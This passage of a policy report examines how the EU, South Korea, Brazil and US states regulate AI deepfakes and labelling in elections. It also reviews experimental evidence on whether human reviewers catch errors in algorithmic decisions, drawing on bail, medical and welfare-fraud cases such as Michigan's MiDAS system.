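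The people who will fill in the forms may not be ready either. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed developers and users of high-risk AI, including in public benefits, and found that they knew much more about data protection than about other rights. This fits Mantelero's criticism of existing assessments. The agency urged them to start preparing regardless of any delay to the Act.

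Public cases in which an assessment alone stopped a system are hard to find. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare fraud model only after a pilot with real applications showed bias. The American agencies that withdrew systems before the April 2026 deadline had to meet several requirements, and it is unclear from their statements whether the impact assessment was decisive. Both the city and the agencies also had a reason to act on the problems they found. Amsterdam had its own test results, and the agencies were under orders to stop any use that did not meet the requirements.

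But the public record probably understates the effect of assessments. If a city drops a plan after two meetings, it usually has no system to register and no form to publish. Canada's database, for instance, contains assessments of systems that departments intended to launch. An assessment can also lead to smaller changes, such as a longer period for objections, that nobody reports as a success.

From December 2027, market surveillance authorities will receive completed templates from across the EU. They could compare what deployers promised with the complaints that follow, and check whether high ratings led anyone to change a system. They would still miss some of the most useful assessments, because a city that decides against using a system does not become a deployer and may not have to notify anyone.

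## Protecting elections and public debate

Review rights help people when a system has made a decision about them, but AI can damage an election without making any such decision. Suppose that three days before the city's council election, an AI-generated recording spreads in which a candidate seems to promise to abolish income support. Many claimants vote against her or stay at home. She can sue for defamation, but voters have no decision to contest, and a correction after the count comes too late to influence their votes.

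Courts can annul an election in extreme cases. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, citing manipulation on social media and hidden campaign funding. But annulment discards millions of honest votes, so legislators have looked for ways to act earlier. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's treaty requires states to seek to protect public debate but leaves the method to them. Democracies have mainly used four tools: labels on AI-generated content, limits on deceptive media around elections, transparency for political advertising, and stricter duties for AI systems meant to influence votes.

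### Labels under Article 50 of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but left most of its transparency rules unchanged. These rules, in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). They assign some duties to providers and others to deployers.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
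| Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer | Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

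The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deepfakes made before August 2026 do not have to be labelled, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists the same maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as for breaching the high-risk duties.

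In the council election, the company behind the voice generator must embed a mark in the recording. Listeners won't hear the mark, so it helps only if a platform or journalist checks for it. The deployer, meaning whoever used the generator, must add an audible or visible label, but the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A rival's campaign manager would therefore have to label the recording, while a private citizen who dislikes the candidate would not. A campaign volunteer might or might not have to. Someone who intends to deceive will probably leave out the label anyway, and may choose a generator that adds no mark.

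For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, Article 50 only requires the deployer to disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The rule for text has a larger exception, which covers any text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* therefore predicts that the rule will have limited practical effect. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement removes a safeguard. An editor who spends an hour skimming forty AI-written articles about the council election could claim the exception for all of them.

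### Who paid for the ad

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires every political ad to carry a label identifying the sponsor and the election or vote concerned. The label must also indicate whether the advertiser targeted the ad at particular people, and link to a notice with details such as the amount spent. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such ads. Online advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or health.

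If a rival party paid to promote the fabricated recording, the label would show voters who was behind it, but not that the candidate never said the words. The regulation requires disclosure when AI helps to target or deliver an ad, while Article 50 deals with AI in the content. The regulation also doesn't cover political views that people express in a personal capacity without payment, so it wouldn't apply to a recording that neighbours share with each other.

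Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU in the autumn of 2025, complaining that the EU's rules on such advertising were unworkable. This made paid manipulation on their services harder, but it also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters, while politicians with many followers can still reach them by posting for free.

### AI systems meant to influence votes

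The AI Act also lists as high-risk any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A chatbot that a party uses to persuade undecided voters would qualify. Software that plans canvassers' routes would not, because the list excludes tools whose output voters never see.

The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, too late for the French presidential election that April. They will require the provider of a campaign chatbot to design it so that people can oversee and stop it. But the overseer will usually work for the campaign, and will have much less reason to stop a chatbot that successfully misleads voters than one that insults them. A party also won't usually have to assess the chatbot's effects on fundamental rights, because Article 27 mainly covers public bodies and public services.

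The high-risk category depends on what the provider intends, so it may miss general chatbots that people ask for voting advice. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested four of them before a parliamentary election and found that they put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases, whatever the voter's views. The providers had not built these chatbots to influence elections, so they could argue that the chatbots are not high-risk, even though the advice might change votes.

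### Bans in South Korea and Brazil

Since January 2024, South Korea's election law has banned making or spreading campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. The ban covers AI-generated audio, images and video that are hard to tell from reality, even if they are labelled. Before that period, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them. Breaking the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, a far harsher penalty than any in the country's AI Basic Act.

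In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes throughout election campaigns, not just in the last weeks. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that imitate a person, living or dead, to help or harm a candidate. It applies even if the person consents, so a candidate may not use a clone of her own voice. Other AI-generated campaign content must carry a clear notice. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand, or the seat if already elected. That threat probably deters campaigns better than a fine they could pay from donations.

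The Brazilian court writes these rules, runs the elections and judges the disputes, so it can order a platform to remove the council recording before the vote. But this arrangement also concentrates power over political speech in a few judges, which is awkward for rules meant to protect democratic institutions.

### Why American courts blocked similar laws

The United States has no federal requirement to disclose AI in political ads. More than half of the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen (The Washington Times, 2026). Federal judges have struck down some of the broadest of these laws.

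California's AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. The ban applied from 120 days before an election and in some cases until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received such content could sue. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, challenged the law on the day the governor signed it. He had published a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire".

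Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. His reasoning, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), goes through the steps of strict scrutiny, the hardest test a speech law can face in the United States:

- **Does the law depend on what people say?** It did, because it covered only election topics. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and it treated broadcasters more leniently than satirists.
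- **Does it fit an old exception to free speech?** California compared it to the law on defamation and fraud. But the state did not have to prove that anybody had relied on the content or suffered actual harm.
- **Does the state have a compelling interest?** Mendez accepted that it did. He agreed that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them at home, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote.
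- **Is there a less restrictive way to protect it?** The law failed here. California could have prohibited only demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or let only injured candidates sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking and existing privacy and defamation law.

California's expert warned that deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to answer. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowd-sourced notes on social media already work at scale, and Mendez found that the state had not shown otherwise.

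California also argued that satirists only had to add a disclaimer. The judge replied that this would "kill the joke", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The lawyers also say the required text would not have fitted on his videos. In the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), Mendez struck down AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove reported deepfakes of candidates close to elections. California appealed, and in March 2026 the plaintiffs filed their reply defending the ruling on AB 2655.

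Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to spread a deceptive deepfake with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months. A disclaimer made a video lawful only if it stayed on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) blocked the law on 30 January, three days before it was due to take effect again. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green. The court objected that the law punished a risk without requiring actual harm. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state’s satire censorship law*, the court feared that officials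 would assess this risk by their own values and might target opponents.

These rulings leave narrower laws in place. Another California law requires candidates and political committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an ad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Kohls has also sued over Minnesota's ban.

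The table shows how the different rules would treat a realistic fabricated video of a candidate.

| Place | Period | Does a label make it lawful? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Always | Yes, under the AI Act | In force since August 2026 |
| South Korea | 90 days before a vote | No; before that period, yes | In force since January 2024 |
| Brazil | During campaigns | No | Adopted in February 2024 |
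| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before a vote, sometimes 60 days after | For satire, for candidates' portrayals of themselves and for broadcasters | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | February to the general election in even years | Yes | Struck down in January 2026 |

### Free speech against free elections

The American judges and the Korean legislators agree that a deepfake can damage an election, but they disagree about how much a state must prove before it restricts speech to prevent that damage.

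The First Amendment requires the state to show that milder measures would fail. This requirement reflects a distrust of officials, who have a personal stake in what voters believe about them. The California case gives some support to this distrust. Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly denounced Kohls's parody before he signed the law, and the state could not tell the court whether the parody was illegal.

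European law lets states restrict election speech more than American law does. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both free expression and free elections, and permits limits on speech that are necessary in a democratic society. In *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the two rights can conflict, and that a state may restrict speech around an election in ways that would not normally be acceptable. It still ruled against Britain, which had prosecuted an anti-abortion campaigner for spending more than £5 on leaflets. In 2013 the court upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which an American court would almost certainly reject.

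South Korea's constitution allows laws to limit rights to protect public order or welfare, as long as they preserve the essence of the right. Brazil's constitution expressly protects the "normality and legitimacy" of elections against abuses of power. Brazil's ban treats flattering and hostile fakes alike, which avoids one of Mendez's objections, but he would almost certainly still find it too broad.

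The American approach is too slow for the council candidate, who has three days to convince people that she never said the words, while a defamation suit takes years. The Korean approach would let the authorities act in time, but they might also remove a joke that every voter understood, and satirists would have to guess what officials find hard to tell from reality. Mendez suggested a rule against false polling dates as an alternative, but it would not help the candidate.

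### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns used AI-generated ads on a large scale. Campaigns spent $187 million to promote them, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million is still small compared with the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact forecast in 2025 for all political advertising in the cycle.

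The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 33 AI-made campaign ads by May and 164 by early September. By 11 October it had found 220 videos, on which campaigns had spent $137 million, as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI.

The 70% figure includes ads in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a handshake, and many states don't require a notice for that, so it does not mean that 70% of the videos were deceptive or illegal. At the other extreme, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

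The true share of undisclosed ads may be higher. For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which made labelled ads easier to find. It also warns that its totals are too low, because viewers often can't tell whether an ad used AI. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent more per unlabelled ad than per labelled one.

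State laws did not prevent this, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the patchwork of state rules. Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI where the law lets them. In a 2024 New York University experiment, AI disclaimers on political ads lowered people's opinion of the candidate who made the ad.

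Nobody has yet shown that these ads changed an election result. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg he worries more generally that voters will decide they can't know what is true and stop believing anything. This could help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Recent experiments suggest that labels help less than lawmakers assume. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved their opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the arguments made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone believed the label. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since a good argument is still good if a machine wrote it, and the texts did not pretend to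 record a real event.

Deepfakes are a better test for election law. In a study from early 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fabricated videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but even people who accepted that it was fake still relied on it to some extent when they judged the person's guilt. Voters who read the label on the Talarico ad might likewise still be influenced by what it showed.

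A label's effect also depends on its wording. In 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on social media posts with more than 7,000 Americans. All of the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims, but those that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the posts. A label such as "AI-generated" doesn't tell viewers whether the content is misleading. It can make people doubt a true claim because the illustration is AI-generated, and it doesn't appear on false claims that use ordinary photographs.

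If labels and corrections leave part of a false belief in place, as these results suggest, a state can argue more convincingly in court that measures milder than a ban don't work. But the same evidence weakens laws such as Hawaii's, which allowed almost any deepfake with a large enough disclaimer. The experiments also measure opinions shortly after people watch or read something, whereas voters in the council election would have three days to hear the candidate's denial, argue with their neighbours and decide.

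## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Viewers in the deepfake experiments still relied on videos that they knew were fake. An official who knows that fraud software makes mistakes may likewise rely on its scores. Oversight rules assume that the official will catch enough mistakes to make the review worthwhile. Researchers have tested this assumption on bankers, judges, doctors and paid volunteers, and have often found it wrong.

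### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but he can also spoil a right one. Let p be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that he spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Suppose the software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions on whether households keep their income support, and 5% of them are wrong. Officials correct 30% of the wrong decisions but also reverse 2% of the right ones. They fix 150 of the 500 errors and add 190 new ones among the 9,500 right decisions, so the total rises from 500 errors to 540.

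| Case | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Officials correct 50% of errors | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Officials spoil only 1% of right decisions | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Software is wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| Software is wrong 2% of the time | 200 | 60 | 196 | 336 |

If the other two numbers stay the same, review starts to help once officials correct more than 38% of the errors, or spoil less than about 1.6% of the right decisions, or the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for review to help. At an error rate of 5% there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so the share of errors that officials correct has to be more than 19 times the share of right decisions they spoil. At 2% it has to be more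 than 49 times. If a vendor improves its software, a reviewer who used to reduce the number of errors could therefore start to increase it, even though he works exactly as before.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a city may want to give wrongful cuts more weight, because a family can lose its flat after a wrongful cut, while an overpayment costs the city some money. If most of the 150 corrected errors were wrongful cuts and most of the 190 new ones were overpayments, the city could reasonably prefer 540 errors to 500. It would then have to decide how many overpayments it accepts to prevent one wrongful cut.

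### Hundreds of experiments compared

Few experiments report d and f directly, but many compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

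When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). A city that buys software because it expects the software to make fewer mistakes than its staff is probably in the second situation. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a benefits official would.

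An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows that whether an AI's errors are caught depends a lot on the human overseer. Participants used one AI to detect fake hotel reviews and another to classify pictures of birds. Both AIs were 73% accurate.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since p was 27% in both tasks, the difference must come from d and f. Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits the numbers, is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the software.

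Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 comparisons support the second figure, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

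Comparing human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone is a strict test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: a person takes over when the system fails, a person finds and corrects its errors, or the two together outperform either alone. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require the third. A city could also expect fewer errors after giving software to officials who used to work without it. But if the software alone would make even fewer, the city needs another reason to let officials make the final decision.

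### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first had 528 Italians and Germans, who served as applicants, add up numbers and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose between two applicants twelve times. They earned more if their chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

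The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the participants which kind of AI they had.

Participants followed the advice equally often with either AI. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Bankers with the generic AI got back 109.8 points on a loan of 100, hardly more than the 109.1 points of those without AI. They would have got 119.8 if they had followed every recommendation.

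Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and the rest of the team, reports that with the generic AI the professionals discriminated against women and chose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German participants still preferred Germans.

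The participants rejected nearly half of the advice, which isn't the usual picture of automation bias, but they did so without regard to its quality. For a reviewer who overrules decisions at random, d equals f. If officials overruled 45% of the 10,000 welfare decisions at random, they would correct 225 errors and create 4,275.

Other reviewers reject advice selectively, which can be worse for equal treatment. Selten and colleagues reported in 2023 that public officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment. In Dutch experiments published the same year, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the person being assessed. They did not find this among civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. An official who already suspects a group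 of fraud may therefore accept high risk scores for its members but question them for everyone else.

Asking officials how they use the software won't reveal the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. The 13 participants who were interviewed generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

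The experiment has limits. The tasks were sums and a game, and the AI's advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants. The professionals also saw only the facts that the AI had used, whereas a real official can telephone the claimant and learn facts that the software lacks.

### Judges with a risk score

One field experiment used real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a written promise or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officer received the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of these hearings. The assessment uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new offences.

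*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that courts made different decisions when they had the score. For people with the second-highest score for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But the share of people who committed new offences did not change significantly (28% when the court had the score, 27% when it did not), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

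It is hard to tell whether a particular bail decision was wrong, because nobody learns what the person would have done without bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the random assignment to address this problem. Suppose that in both groups, 70 of every 100 people would stay out of trouble if released. If judges release 50 of these 70 with the score and 48 without it, they demand unnecessary bail from 20 people with the score and 22 without it. This comparison doesn't require identifying the individuals.

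In interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the score made judges agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change their error rate. The researchers also calculated that following the recommendation in every case would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model they tried in its place. Human discretion protected people here, contrary to what the pooled laboratory results would suggest. This still fits the pattern seen with the birds, because the judges were better than the software.

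Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred only about 5% of those arrested. If bail decisions hardly affect outcomes, even a perfect reviewer can't improve those outcomes much.

In Utah the software was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same instrument with 9,855 cases, which judges decided from paper files without hearing from anyone. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the score, judges demanded cash bail although the instrument would have recommended release. With the score, this fell to 46.1%. When the instrument favored release, judges agreed about 20% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% if they could.

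Such effects may not last. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, report that introducing risk scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but that the effect was gone after two months. A test of oversight in its first month could therefore be a poor guide to how it works in its second year. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

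### Doctors with language models

Doctors are trained experts, so they should be among the better overseers. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. This difference may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

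*AI Consilium* (2026) reports more encouraging results from later trials. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 gave better answers about how to treat patients, but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI outperform the AI alone. However, written cases favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

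Jabbour and colleagues showed in 2023 that advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning, which should have exposed the bias, only reduced the loss to 9.1 points.

Two studies of pathologists come closer to measuring d and f. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. The experts corrected 29 of their own errors but abandoned 38 correct judgments, a net increase of nine errors. Here the AI was checking the experts rather than the reverse, but the same arithmetic applies.

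The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), had a better result. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists did worse with its help in 32 readings, 12 of them because they adopted its mistake, but they improved more often than they got worse. However, software this accurate leaves reviewers few errors to correct. If pathologists corrected half of the 120 errors, they would cancel the benefit by wrongly changing 60 of the AI's 5,144 correct readings, or about 1.2%.

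### Green's objection and the blame for errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, argued that if reviewers often fail, a law that requires them may cause harm as well as waste their time. He surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, others stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He found that all of them were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption the evidence did not support.

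His main worry is that the assumption lets oversight rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", a phrase that Wilson and colleagues quote. For example, a city might hesitate to use a fraud score that is wrong about many families. But once an official has to approve each cut, the same score looks acceptable, and the council may stop asking whether it should use the software at all.

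The city and the vendor can also blame the official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, a task people are known to do badly.

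Something similar could happen to an official with six minutes per file. When a wrongful cut becomes public, the city can blame him because he signed it, even if its own figures show that officials miss 70% of errors. Gaube and colleagues describe this as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. He could use the figures in his defence only if the city had collected them.

As a remedy, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm. This is more demanding than the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, in which the city must describe its oversight but does not have to test it.

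### Reasons for oversight apart from accuracy

Green's critics can reply that people want human oversight for reasons besides reducing errors. A claimant may want to explain her seasonal work to somebody who can understand it, and may want a person who owes her reasons to decide her income. She might feel wronged by an automatic refusal even if it was correct. The French law of 1978 responded partly to the fear that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility for decisions.

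These are good reasons to offer a conversation with an official, but weak reasons to require his signature. If he clicks "confirm" without reading her letter, he hasn't listened to her or taken responsibility in any useful sense. Requiring review for the sake of dignity can also harm people if it adds errors. The 40 additional mistakes in the starting example affect households, some of which would probably prefer a correct decision by software.

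Accountability requires someone to answer for the decision, but not necessarily the official who handled the file. The manager who chose the software, set the threshold and gave each official 400 cases had more influence on the number of wrongful cuts. Requiring her to publish the error rates and defend them before the council would improve accountability more than requiring a second signature.

The experiments may also understate what a good official can do. In many of them, the person and the AI work from the same facts, so the person can contribute only judgment. An official who obtains an applicant's missing payslips also changes the information used to make the decision. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases, but it gives no error rates.

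### Designs that improve detection

Laws mention training more often than any other remedy, but it helps less than one might hope. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases with advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%. Evidently, people who know that a system makes mistakes can still fail to notice them.

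Practice with actual errors seems more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had seen an automated system fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Spain's AI agency recommends a similar exercise, a "forced error" mode.

Planting errors during normal work also addresses people's tendency to overlook rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for an object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So d is likely to fall as the software improves and errors become rarer, which makes the condition for useful review even harder to meet. Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images partly to counter this tendency. A city could add invented files containing known errors to each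 official's queue, as long as no real payment depended on them.

Another option is to ask officials for their own judgment before they see the score. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) lists this kind of deliberate friction among the remedies for over-reliance. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The protection is incomplete, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimates first and still abandoned some correct judgments. Time pressure did not make them do this more often (the rate stayed at about 7%), but it made their errors larger. Giving officials more time per file may therefore reduce the size of errors without preventing all of them.

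The largest gain may come from choosing which files officials review. Suppose the software can identify 1,000 uncertain cases in which it is wrong 20% of the time. Officials who still correct 30% of errors and spoil 2% of right decisions would remove 60 errors and create 16. If they left the other 9,000 cases alone, total errors would fall from 500 to 456, instead of rising to 540 as they would if officials reviewed every case. But most claimants would then receive a decision that no human had reviewed, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

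The city could instead divide the work within each file. The software might compare bank records with declared income, while an official checks whether any discrepancy has an innocent explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that experiments with some division of labour had better results, but they warn that other features of those experiments could be the cause.

None of these measures removes the need to monitor results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For the fraud score, this would mean checking a sample of finished cases thoroughly enough to know the right answer, including cases where the official agreed with the software.

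The sample has to be larger than an office might expect. Among 1,000 ordinary files with an error rate of 5%, only about 50 contain an error. If officials caught 15 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, so the city still wouldn't know whether it had passed the 38% at which review starts to help. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but it would also make errors more common and officials more alert, so the measured rate would be higher than the rate on an ordinary day.

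## Government systems that tested the safeguards

Agencies rarely re-examine enough finished cases to learn how often their staff miss errors. Michigan's unemployment agency did so for more than 60,000 fraud findings, but only after lawyers and a member of Congress pressured it. Its records, and those of systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Poland, show how human oversight worked when people's income depended on it.

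### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, a program called MiDAS searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud, such as unreported wages. It could then determine that a claimant had committed fraud and set a penalty, which was 400% under the law, according to the Associated Press (2017). MiDAS decided most cases automatically and passed the rest to an investigator.

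The state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted figure of 93%, which appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

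The investigators seem to have helped, but this was not an experiment, and their cases may have differed from the others. A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing, since most of these people had been overpaid without intending to cheat.

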